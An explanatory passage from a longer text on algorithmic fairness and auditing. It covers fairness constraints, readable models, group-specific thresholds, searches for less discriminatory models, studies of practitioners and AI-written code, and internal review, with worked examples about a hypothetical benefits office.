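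The constraint also applies only when every other fact stays the same. A new loan increases both a borrower's debt and her number of open accounts, so a model that rewards open accounts could still raise her score. The developer may also choose the wrong direction for the constraint. A borrower with no debt may have no record of repaying any, so moderate debt can be a good sign.

### Models simple enough to read

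Caruana's team found the asthma pattern because their model was readable. Its score was a sum of separate effects, so doctors could inspect each fact's effect and remove it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use only readable models, unless none performs as well as a black box.

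She argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model would be the model. She also argues that readable models are usually only slightly less accurate, if at all, when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, as they do in credit or benefits. Her main example is a set of three if-then rules that use only age, sex and number of past offences. The rules predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, the court software that ProPublica investigated, which can draw on more than 100 facts. Anyone can see that the rules treat men aged 18 to 20 more harshly than women of the same age, and can object to it.

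In *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan argue that simplicity can harm disadvantaged groups. A simple model gives the same score to people who differ in ways it ignores. They prove that, under their assumptions, some more complex model is always both more accurate and more equitable, because it can identify strong candidates whom the simple model scores the same as weaker ones. They also show that simplifying a model can create an incentive to use group membership against people.

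Readable models also do not always help people catch mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw a clear model with few inputs could predict its output better but were worse at noticing when it made a large error, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

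Rudin's case for readable models is strongest for the kind of system a benefits office would use, where the data is tabular, the office must give reasons, and its lawyers need to compare the rule with the statute. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a better complex model exists, but not that the office could find or recognise it. Rudin's case is much weaker for images and free text, where individual inputs have no simple meaning. In both settings, someone still has to judge whether the rule is right, because a readable rule can be wrong, as Robodebt's was.

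### Setting a different threshold for each group

An organisation that cannot retrain a vendor's model can still change its threshold. Hardt and colleagues propose choosing a separate threshold for each group so that their error rates match under one of two standards. Equal opportunity requires that people who deserve the good outcome get it at the same rate in every group. Equalised odds also requires equal rates among people who do not deserve it.

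They illustrated the cost with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed that a lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers with a given score keep up with their debts, and calculated its profit under five policies for four ethnic groups.

| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
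| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Same approval rate in every group | 69.8% |

Using a single threshold for all applicants cost the lender almost nothing, but creditworthy Black applicants were much less likely to qualify than creditworthy White or Asian ones, partly because the scores predicted less well for them. Equal opportunity removes that difference. Equalised odds costs the lender more because the lender can't use its better predictions for White applicants and has to classify everyone as poorly as the group it predicts worst. It may also require a lottery for people with middling scores.

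Hardt and colleagues see the lost profit as partly a benefit. When a lender uses a single threshold, poor predictions harm applicants, who can do nothing about them. Equal opportunity shifts that harm to the lender, which can collect better data. They recommend collecting better data first and adjusting thresholds only if that is no longer possible.

The benefits office flags everyone who scores above 0.25, and its false positive rate is 6.7% in group A and 15% in group B. Suppose group B's scores are distributed as follows:

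| Score | Overpaid | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 160 | 1,360 |
| 0.25 to 0.45 | 80 | 133 |
| Above 0.45 | 160 | 107 |

If the office raises the threshold for group B to 0.45, wrongful flags in that group fall from 240 to 107, or 6.7% of its correct claims, the same rate as in group A. Correct flags also fall, from 240 to 160, so the detection rate drops from 60% to 40%, while precision rises from 50% to 60%.

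The 133 people whose payments are correct gain the most, because they avoid an investigation. The 80 overpaid people also avoid one, though some may owe a larger debt if the office discovers the mistake later. The public loses whatever money the office would have recovered from the overpaid people, but the office has 213 fewer cases to investigate. Nothing changes for the 480 people in group A whom the system wrongly flags, and some of them could reasonably complain.

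The office could also equalise the rates by lowering group A's threshold until 15% of its correct claims were flagged. That would subject another 600 people to wrongful investigation and help nobody in group B. An office that adopts an equality constraint should therefore also set a maximum error rate.

Critics in the United States can object that separate thresholds amount to disparate treatment, because a claimant from group A who scores 0.30 faces an investigation while one from group B with the same score does not. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and a public body that sorted people by race would have to pass the strictest constitutional test. A defender can answer that a single threshold exposes correct claimants in group B to more than twice the risk of investigation.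 That may be a good moral argument, but it does not remove the legal problem, which is one reason developers prefer constraints that use group membership only during training.

### Referring uncertain cases to a person

The system can leave uncertain claims to a caseworker. The office might investigate claims that score above 0.45, leave alone those below 0.25 and have a caseworker read the files in between. In group B, the caseworker would read 213 files, 80 of which contain an overpayment. The same bands would apply to both groups, so the rule would avoid the legal objection to separate thresholds.

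Ferrara describes a method that lets an existing ranking model, without being retrained, abstain when its uncertainty is high. The method takes staff time, and its benefit depends on whether caseworkers have information the model lacks and use it well.

A middling score is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty, because the model may give a confident score to a claimant unlike anyone in its training data. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Erik Jones and colleagues found that letting models abstain on their least confident cases raised average accuracy on the rest, but often widened the gaps between groups and lowered accuracy for some groups. A model that is confidently wrong about a minority will decide cases it should refer. The office should therefore measure each group's error rates separately for referred and unreferred cases.

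### Algorithms that may return no model

All these methods deliver a model even if it meets the constraint only on the training data. *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (2019), by Philip Thomas and colleagues, presents algorithms that can return no model instead. The user states a limit and a confidence level, and the algorithm then works in three steps.

1. It divides the data into two parts and uses one to find a candidate model that it expects to pass.
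2. It measures the candidate on the other part and calculates how bad the true result could plausibly be.
3. It returns the candidate if even that pessimistic figure is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

Suppose the benefits office wants to be 95% confident that group B's false positive rate is at most five percentage points above group A's. It holds back 2,000 correct claims from group A and 500 from group B. The candidate wrongly flags 6% of the first group and 8% of the second, a gap of two points. The typical chance error in that gap is:

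√(0.06 × 0.94/2,000 + 0.08 × 0.92/500) = 0.013

The office adds 1.645 times this figure to the gap, which gives an upper limit of 4.2 points, so the candidate passes. If it had held back only 400 and 100 claims, the upper limit would be 6.9 points, and the algorithm would return no model even with the same measured gap. "No solution" can therefore mean either that no acceptable model exists or only that the office has too little data.

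Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on the records of about 43,000 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance exam scores. Standard methods predicted grades that were, on average, too high for men and too low for women. The new algorithms kept the difference in average error between men and women within the chosen limit, but were somewhat less accurate.

The guarantee holds only if the office follows the whole procedure, including stopping when a candidate fails. An office might instead keep testing new candidates on the same held-back claims until one passed. If each of 14 unsafe models had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be 51%. The guarantee also assumes that future claimants resemble past ones and that the office chose a limit worth enforcing.

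### Looking for a less discriminatory model

D'Amour and colleagues found that models that perform equally well on held-out data can behave differently in use, which makes testing harder. It also means that an organisation can train several models of about equal accuracy and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. That model could be the less discriminatory alternative that a person suing over disparate impact has to identify. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes such an alternative as a procedure that serves the same goal with less disparate impact and that the defendant could have found without undue hardship.

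Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a court cannot rely on measured performance alone to decide whether a model qualifies as a less discriminatory alternative. They imagine a plaintiff who has both a lender's development data and the records of later applicants. She could propose a rule that approves everyone in the development data who repaid, and everyone who applied later. This rule would have perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no disparity on the second, but no lender could use it. They think the court should ask whether one could reasonably expect the alternative to be as accurate as the original and less discriminatory on new applicants, considering, for example, whether it is far more complex.

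Suppose a lender picks arbitrarily between two models that looked identical before launch, and later records show that the model it rejected would have had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues think that a court judging the lender's past conduct should consider only what the lender could have known beforehand, but that a court deciding which model the lender should use from now on has reason to consider all the evidence, including the later records. These purposes can conflict, and Laufer and colleagues leave the choice between them to the courts.

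A company might object that accuracy and equality inevitably conflict. Laufer and colleagues calculate when that becomes true. They measure a model's usefulness as its detection rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ is the relative cost of false positives. A rule with no gap in flag rates can be as useful as the existing model as long as that model's usefulness is no higher than:

U* = 1 − min(n_B/n₊, λ × n_A/n₋) × (r_B − r_A)

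Here n_A and n_B are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of overpaid and correct claims, and r_A and r_B are the overpayment rates, where group B has the higher rate. If λ is 1, the limit for the benefits office is 1 − min(2,000/1,200, 8,000/8,800) × 0.1, or 0.91. Its system finds 60% of overpayments and wrongly flags 8.2% of correct claims, so its usefulness is 0.52. This is so far below the limit that the office can't claim arithmetic prevents it from closing the gap.

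That does not mean it could build such a model, because the calculation assumes that someone already knows which claims contain an overpayment. Laufer and colleagues warn against reading it as a promise. The rule that reaches the limit of 0.91 is also unattractive because it flags every overpaid claim and then another 800 correct claims from group A, just to make the flag rates equal.

### Upstart and its monitor

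The dispute over how much accuracy a company must give up arose in practice at Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to assess applicants for loans from partner banks. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, tested Upstart's website with invented borrowers. It reported that a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay more for a loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. That December, Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to have the law firm Relman Colfax independently monitor its lending.

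Relman Colfax, the monitor, found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a lower rate. The firm identified an alternative model with a smaller disparity, but the two sides disagreed about whether it was accurate enough. Relman Colfax argued that a loss of accuracy within the uncertainty of the measurement should not rule an alternative out. Upstart maintained that even a small loss could matter to its business. Relman Colfax's final report, in March 2024, recorded an impasse.

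A loss too small to detect reliably may still be real, and a lender that accepted one at every update could lose a lot over several years. But a lender that cannot show that an alternative model is worse has a weak case that its own is necessary. A workable rule would set the largest acceptable loss in advance, in money or defaults, and require enough data to detect a loss of that size.

American regulators have not settled how much extra cost a company must accept to use a less discriminatory alternative. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the federal housing department said in 2020 that a company need not accept an alternative with "materially greater costs", but said in 2023 that some added cost would not by itself disqualify one.

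### When a search may stop

Companies also object that the search for a less discriminatory model could go on forever, since the next model might always be better. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. But they also show that a company with full information about the population could efficiently find a model very close to the best one. The objection therefore fails if the law requires only a meaningful improvement.

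Hays and colleagues, in a version of their paper from May 2026, give a rule for when to stop. A company sets γ, the smallest expected reduction in the gap that justifies the cost of training one more model. It retrains with new random choices, discards models that are not accurate enough, and keeps track of the smallest gap so far, u. The expected gain from the next model is the probability that it beats u, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The company knows neither figure, but after t models (for t above 1) it can be confident that the probability is at most:

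p = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

Here δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong, such as 5%. No gap can fall below zero, so the improvement cannot exceed u, and the company may stop once u × p is at most γ. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, the bound remains valid if the company checks it after every model.

Suppose the benefits office has cut the gap in flag rates from 12 percentage points to eight. After 60 models, p is 0.113, so one more model would reduce the gap by at most 0.9 points on average. If the smallest gap is still eight points after 500 models, that limit is 0.15 points. An office that set γ at 0.2 points could have stopped after 351 models and then shown a court the calculation.

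They tested the rule on public data about income, employment and mortgages. For each combination of dataset and method, they trained 5,000 models on samples of 3,000 people and repeated this 45 times. The gap between White and other people often varied by about 20 percentage points across models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. After about 60 models, the true gain from training another was only hundredths of a percentage point. The rule generally trained tens of models more than necessary, and sometimes many more, because it relies on so few assumptions. Each model cost only about $0.00004, so the extra computing hardly mattered.

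These results probably overstate how well the method works. Hays and colleagues point out that lenders train on hundreds of thousands or millions of records, so their models should vary less and cost more to train. The rule also covers only one kind of search. A company could show that further retraining is pointless even though training the model to predict a different target would have reduced the gap far more, as it did for the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

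Another risk of choosing the best of many models is that the smallest measured gap may be due to chance. In a test on census income data, Laufer and colleagues retrained a model up to 100 times and chose the version with the smallest gap on separate evaluation data. On a third set of data, the gap still shrank on average, with no loss of usefulness, but the more models they trained, the less likely they were to have picked the truly best one.

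*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out a statistical test, which it credits to Liu and Molinari, for whether an acceptable alternative to the current algorithm exists. The alternative must be at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. This protects every group from a loss of accuracy, which a standard based on overall accuracy would not. The test almost never wrongly rejects its null hypothesis, and almost always rejects it when it is false by a margin that matters in practice, but a regulator can count on this only with a large sample.

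### What a constraint guarantees

A constraint limits one quantity, measured for chosen groups on chosen data, which can reveal little about whether a model is fair. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with two lenders. One scores applicants on their financial behaviour and a fact that merely identifies their group, such as the language they speak at home. The other uses only income, which differs between the groups and directly determines who repays. Most people would object more to the first lender, but Hardt and colleagues construct the cases so that group, score and repayment are related in exactly the same way in both. Any test that uses only those three facts must therefore give both lenders the same result. For this reason, they present their standard as a way to find possible problems, not as proof that a system is fair or unfair.

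The guarantee also covers only the groups the developer named. After the benefits office raises group B's threshold, it wrongly flags 107 of the group's 1,600 correct claims. If 400 of the correct claims come from families with children, and 60 of the wrongful flags fall on them, their false positive rate is still 15%, while the rate for the rest of the group is 3.9%. Michael Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering" in a 2018 paper, and propose training procedures that limit the gap for a very large number of overlapping subgroups at once. Those procedures need enough data on each subgroup to measure it, so the smallest ones remain unprotected.

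A limit can also hold overall but fail for individual jobs. Bommasani and colleagues found this with pymetrics, even though the company had constrained its models during training.

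## What developers can and cannot judge about their own systems

Every method for limiting a model depends on someone making good choices. For example, a developer has to know which groups to include in a fairness constraint, and whether an input should raise or lower the model's output before fixing the direction of its effect.

Developers can fall short in four ways. They may lack technical knowledge, such as what a fairness measure calculates. They may not know the setting, for example when a benefits office sends letters and why. They may fail to foresee whom the system could harm. And they may see a problem but have no incentive to raise it or no authority to fix it. The right remedy depends on the cause. For example, a course on fairness measures will not help a developer whose manager has already set the launch date.

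### What 161 studies of practitioners report

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who develop AI in companies, including engineers, designers and managers. The studies appeared between 2019 and August 2025 and cover work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. More than 120 found that practitioners, even those whose job includes this work, often lack the expertise or training to do it well. More than 120 also mention that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development.

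The review also records progress. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not considered fairness relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no fairness issues. Participants in later studies usually knew about these issues, and many worked at companies with fairness-testing procedures and used published toolkits. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people in the field had come to take ethics more seriously.

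Most of this evidence is self-report. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and they can't report mistakes they haven't noticed. Only nine studies included participants from Asia. The review also leaves out studies that covered only public-sector developers, so it may not describe a benefits office's own staff. All the reviewers had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. The agreement among so many studies is good evidence that practitioners feel underprepared, but researchers have to watch developers work to find out how often a lack of skill produces a faulty system.

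### Data scientists looking for planted faults

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues asked six data scientists at a large technology company which problems came up in their daily work, and identified six common ones. They then turned each problem into a test, using a model that predicted from 1994 census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average, 38, which is a common way to fill gaps in data. The model then treated being 38 as a strong sign of a high income.

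Eleven data scientists each examined the data and a model with one of two tools. Five used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the facts behind it. Six used a generalised additive model (GAM), a readable model that, like Caruana's pneumonia model, adds up a separate effect for each fact. The researchers asked a question aimed at each problem and counted the problem as found if the answer expressed any confusion or suspicion.

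| Problem | Data scientists who found it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work on current data | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages replaced with the average | 4 |
| Education recorded twice, so each version looks less important | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer recorded under three names | 1 |

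On average, people found 2.5 of the six problems, even with this generous scoring, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One of them looked at the spike at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. They showed about half of them charts with the names of the facts rearranged, so that the least important facts appeared to matter most. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they considered it just as ready for use and were no more likely to mention a suspicion. Across all the groups, about two-thirds thought the model was ready. More experienced people were less easily misled by the rearranged charts.

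People who used the GAM read the charts more accurately and with less effort than those who used SHAP. This supports Rudin's case for readable models, though one of the researchers, Caruana, helped develop this kind of GAM.

The participants had not built the model and would not have to answer for it, so they may have checked it less carefully than they would check their own. Eleven people from one company are also too few to give a reliable rate. But Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which practitioners and lay people also misused or over-trusted such tools, and Deng and colleagues cite others published from 2023 to 2025.

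### Misusing fairness tools

Deng and colleagues describe similar problems with fairness toolkits, software packages that calculate measures such as impact ratios and error rates for each group. In interview studies from 2021 to 2025, people who wanted to use these toolkits often didn't understand how the measures differed. In a 2022 study, some participants tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data, which leaves its proxies in place. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every measure in a toolkit without knowing which were appropriate, then used the ones they picked to argue that the model was fair.

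The developer of the benefits office's system, for example, could easily leave out the unequal false positive rates while truthfully reporting that the system has equal precision and detection rates in both groups and passes the four-fifths rule. A reader could not tell whether the developer was hiding the difference or had not understood which measure mattered to claimants.

A short rule, written before anyone runs the toolkit, would prevent this by stating which measures the office will report and what gap it will accept. Developers can calculate the measures, but choosing them requires a judgement about which errors do the most harm.

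### Biased programmers or biased data

People often blame a system's bias on its programmers. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested that explanation on about 400 machine-learning engineers. Roughly four-fifths were taking a university programming course, and the rest were more experienced freelancers. Each wrote an algorithm to predict people's maths test scores from facts in a job application, and applied it to 20,000 new people whose true scores the researchers knew.

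The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

1. Engineers in the control group received an unrepresentative sample of people to train on.
2. A second group received a representative sample.
3. A third group received the unrepresentative sample and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
4. The last group received the unrepresentative sample, the reminder and a short plain-language paper on how to correct for such a sample.

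The bias came mostly from the data. Engineers with a representative sample produced less biased predictions, and about a third of that improvement came from extra effort. They worked longer and responded more to incentives, presumably because an extra hour of work achieves more with good data.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less scattered. The difference matters because an error can be random or systematic. Suppose a woman's true score is 250, and four engineers predict 220, 230, 250 and 260. Their average is 240, so they underestimate her by 10 points. After a reminder, four engineers might predict 235, 238, 242 and 245. The mean squared error separates the two kinds of error:

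mean squared error = bias² + variance

The reminder reduces the mean squared error from 350 (10² + 250) to 114.5 (10² + 14.5). The predictions are much more accurate, but they still underestimate her by 10 points on average. A manager who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the reminder had removed the bias.

The technical paper reduced bias among engineers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. An office that gives its developers a guide therefore needs to check that they have applied it correctly.

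Cowgill and colleagues also found no evidence that women, engineers from minorities, or those who showed less implicit bias on a psychological test wrote less biased algorithms. But prediction errors were correlated within demographic groups, especially among men, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman gave better results than averaging those of two men. If two sets of predictions each have an error variance of v, and r is the correlation between their errors, the variance of the average is:

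v × (1 + r) / 2

If two engineers' estimates each have an error variance of 100, averaging them reduces the variance to 90 when the correlation between their errors is 0.8, and to 60 when it is 0.2. Averaging cannot remove a mistake that both engineers make, such as one they learned from the same distorted records.

These results come from one task, and most of the engineers did it as homework. They concern bias in predictions, so they don't cover a badly chosen target or a harmful use of accurate scores. Still, they suggest that an office with a limited budget should first pay for a better sample of claims. Developers can ask for one, but only the office can order investigations of randomly chosen claims.

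### Knowing the setting

The same developer might predict loan defaults one year and hospital admissions the next. In *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) note that practitioners rarely have expertise in the field that a given model serves. They interviewed 17 people, mostly at start-ups, and found a tendency to leave responsibility to users and experts in the field. This is risky if doctors or benefits caseworkers assume that the developers have tested everything.

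The faults that earlier testers found often depended on the meaning of a record, such as a billing code for sepsis. A developer could easily think that the number of letters the benefits office has sent is a useful predictor, but any caseworker could explain that the office sends them after an investigation begins.

Experts in the field make mistakes too. Managers at a shopping company told their data team to look for customers who browsed wedding dresses, then honeymoons, then baby products. The team could not find the pattern. It lacked some of the data it needed, but the employee Hopkins and Booth interviewed also suspected that fewer people follow this sequence than the managers assumed. Some other interviewees saw a manager's strong intuition as a warning sign, especially if the manager knew little about data.

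It is hard for developers to combine their knowledge with that of experts and users. In studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, doctors had little time for repeated meetings, and privacy rules stopped developers from showing them internal data. Other teams invited experts to evaluate a model but could not afford them or find a time that suited them. Companies usually involved users only after finishing the main features, when users could point out faults but could hardly change the system's purpose.

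Developers' values may also differ from those of the people affected. A 2022 survey in the review compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of Americans. The public gave higher priority to transparency, accountability and privacy, while practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance. Asking even a conscientious developer what claimants would object to is therefore a poor substitute for asking the claimants.

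### Foreseeing harm

A developer who understands both the mathematics and the setting can still overlook a harm. Amsterdam's engineers, for example, did not think to check how their system treated applicants with children. In early studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, some developers had discovered biases "by happenstance", and many teams looked for bias only after someone outside had reported it.

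Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets help engineers recognize ethical problems. A datasheet is a document that describes a dataset, including why and how it was collected, what it contains, and which uses suit it. Machine-learning engineers thought aloud while working with unfamiliar facial recognition data, some with a datasheet and some without. Those with a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often, and relied on it heavily to understand the problems.

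Boyd distinguishes noticing a problem, understanding its details and deciding what to do about it, and she reports benefits for the first two. If a datasheet for the north-and-south example recorded that investigators had checked twice as many southern claims, a developer would have a good chance of spotting the distorted target. She would still have to decide whether to correct the data or stop the project. Engineers who already know their data might also gain less than Boyd's participants did. And whoever writes a datasheet can only warn of problems they know about.

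Guides may also help. Practitioners in a 2023 study said Google's *People + AI Guidebook* had revealed risks to customers that they had overlooked, though this is again self-report. Most tools that Deng and colleagues describe focus on a finished model's output. Few help developers choose the problem or label the data, which is where the hospital cost model and Amsterdam's "investigation worthy" label went wrong.

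There is less evidence on how well developers foresee harms than on their technical skill, partly because foresight is hard to test. Researchers can plant a fault in a dataset and see who finds it, but they have no easy way to do the same with an unforeseen harm. It would therefore be unwise to treat a developer's failure to think of any harm as evidence that a system is safe.

### Codes of ethics

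Organisations have often responded to these problems by publishing principles. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) counted more than 70 documents on AI ethics from the previous three years, with broadly similar principles. They argued that agreeing on principles does not by itself change how anyone designs a system, and cited a survey in which 79% of technology workers wanted practical resources for handling ethical questions.

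McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, had already tested one such document, the code of ethics that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, adopted in 1972 and updated in 2018. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short dilemmas, such as whether to report a problem or how much user data to collect. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company. About half read that its culture was based on strong ethical standards, while the others read that it was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of the code.

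Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. One decision, based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, was whether to write software that evades a test. The published counts imply that 43% of professionals who saw the code agreed to write it, compared with 38% of those who did not.

This is limited evidence against codes. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, only a gap of roughly 19 percentage points or more would have been statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Both groups had also read that the company valued ethics, so the comparison tests only what the code's text adds to that statement. A code may also work in other ways, such as by giving an employee something to cite when refusing an order.

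Examples may influence people more than principles do. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the software, while 12 of the other 44 had. But students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow such news may be more cautious anyway, so a company should not expect the same effect from a slide about Volkswagen.

### Incentive and authority

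According to McNamara and colleagues, Volkswagen's engineers objected to management about the software but did not go to the authorities. They did not lack knowledge, so more training would not have changed the outcome.

The gap between what people think and what they can do appears in smaller studies too. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI. All six said that considering ethics was useful for their organisation but that their AI development practices did not take it into account. They did worry about related matters, such as whether they could trace how a system worked, but not every company had acted on these worries.

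Deng and colleagues' review suggests that awareness has improved more than resources have. Teams responsible for fairness and safety are still short of staff. Product teams often set their deadlines and budgets, which leaves time only for superficial tests. Practitioners report resistance from leaders when this work would cost money or delay a launch, and some choose other work because it has more support. The pressure is greater at start-ups, where a delay can threaten the company's survival.

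Practitioners say that four arguments help them get support for the work: it takes little effort, it protects long-term profit and reputation, customers want it, and the law requires it. The profit argument gives a company no reason to fix a harm that its customers never see, such as when a benefits model wrongly flags a claimant, who is not the company's customer.

Legal duties have a stronger effect on developers, but they can also discourage thought. Vakkuri and colleagues concluded that regulation forces developers to consider ethical issues. Yet the healthcare developer they interviewed said that his company thought about ethics less because clear rules already covered it. Studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare in Deng and colleagues' review found organisations that formally required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or assigned qualified staff. A useful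 legal duty would therefore specify who does the testing, what skills they need and how much time they get. Developers also lose an argument for doing this work when governments postpone such duties, as the EU has, or stop enforcing them, as American agencies have with disparate impact rules.

### What developers see that others miss

Outsiders would not necessarily do better on their own. Data scientists supplied the six problems that Kaur and colleagues used, so the profession knew about faults that its individual members overlooked. Almost all the participants also recognised that a model trained on old data might fail on new data, a risk that a caseworker or a lawyer might not have thought to ask about.

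Developers also know about faults that cannot be detected from a single set of decisions. D'Amour and colleagues showed that retraining a model on the same data can produce different weaknesses. Two of Hopkins and Booth's interviewees knew this from experience, one of them at a pet-care start-up whose models analysed videos of dogs. The usual precaution is to train several models and use the best, but the start-up could not afford it. An auditor who saw only the final model would not know that the company had skipped this step.

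Developers can also fix flaws. Outsiders found the flaw in the hospital cost software, but its manufacturer had to change the target. An organisation that excluded developers from reviewing their own system would lose the people best able to explain a strange result and correct it.

### When AI writes the code

Developers now often have AI systems write their code. Someone still has to test a learned rule's outcomes, but the developers may know less about their own system. Suppose a developer at the benefits office asks an AI assistant to prepare past claims for training, and the assistant fills in missing incomes with the average and groups family sizes into bands. She would at least have known about these choices if she had written the code herself. Accepting the finished code puts her in much the same position as Kaur and colleagues' participants, who examined data that someone else had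 prepared and missed more than half of the problems.

She also has more code to read. Suppose two developers used to write 500 lines a week and spent two and a half hours checking each other's work, at 200 lines an hour. If an assistant now produces 3,000 lines a week, checking them at the same speed takes 15 hours. If the developers can spare only eight hours, 1,400 lines go unread. The office could limit how much new code it accepts, or have people read only the parts that affect decisions, such as those that select and label past claims.

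Developers can also be too confident in their work. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 people programming tasks that involved security. Those who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. The assistant was a 2022 model, and current ones are far better, so the study doesn't show how many faults AI-written code contains today. But better code could make overconfidence worse, because reviewers who rarely find a mistake may stop looking carefully.

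Bias is particularly hard to spot by reading code. *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code* (2026) used repeated rounds of labelling to reach a consensus for its reference set of biased AI-written code. A developer who skims hundreds of lines before a deadline is unlikely to spot bias as reliably.

In several studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners working with generative AI struggled to say what a fair output would be when a model can produce almost any text. They also often build on models that another company trained, so they know little about the training data.

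AI assistants can also make checking easier. An assistant could write a program that recalculates each group's error rates after every change, a task that a busy team might otherwise postpone. But if the same assistant writes the model's code and the test, both may contain the same misunderstanding, such as treating every overpayment as fraud. A caseworker should therefore work out by hand how sample claims should be treated, and the developers should check the system against those answers.

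### Dividing the work

The evidence supports giving different questions to different people. At the benefits office, the division might look like this:

| Question | Who should answer it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code work as intended, and do repeated training runs agree? | Developers | They have the access and know these faults |
| What does each record mean, and when do staff enter it? | Caseworkers | Developers rarely know the setting |
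| Which harms matter most, and what would make the system unacceptable? | Claimants and their advocates, before design begins | Developers' priorities differ from the public's |
| Should the office pay for a random sample of claims? | Managers, on the developers' advice | Better data reduces bias more than reminders do, but developers cannot order investigations |
| Are the tests complete, and do the results support the claims? | A second team that did not build the system | Skilled people miss faults and remain confident |
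| Should the system go live? | Someone who does not depend on the launch date | People under pressure to launch may not act on what they know |

Developers should help with most of the questions in the table, but they should have the final say only on the first.

A second team would also miss problems. Judging by how often Kaur and colleagues' participants found each problem, two data scientists working independently would together find about 3.6 of the six. They would most often miss that one type of employer appeared under three names. Only one participant in 11 noticed this, so about five pairs in six would miss it. Someone who had worked with the records might have seen at once that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" meant the same thing, so the office would probably gain more from pairing a data scientist with a caseworker than from adding a second data scientist.

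## Organising review inside the organisation

An organisation needs an internal review process to ensure that the questions divided among developers, caseworkers and claimants are answered before launch. The process needs a set order of work, a document at each step and a person who can refuse to release the system.

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, describe a process for review by an organisation's own staff. Their main argument for internal review is that staff, unlike most outsiders, can see the training data and earlier versions of the model, and can act before the system harms anyone.

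### Five stages

The process has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact here is any document or record the work produces. The table applies the stages to the benefits office and adds a decision the office could take at the end of each one.

| Stage | Who acts | Main documents | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Reviewers, with claimants' advocates and experts on benefits | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment | Continue, change the purpose or stop |
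| Mapping | Reviewers, who interview developers, caseworkers and managers | List of who is responsible for what; interview notes; first list of possible failures | Which failures to test first |
| Artifact collection | Developers, who hand over their records; reviewers, who check them | Checklist, datasheet, model card | Whether the records are good enough to start testing |
| Testing | Reviewers | Test results; chart of risks by likelihood and severity | Which failures the developers must fix before launch |
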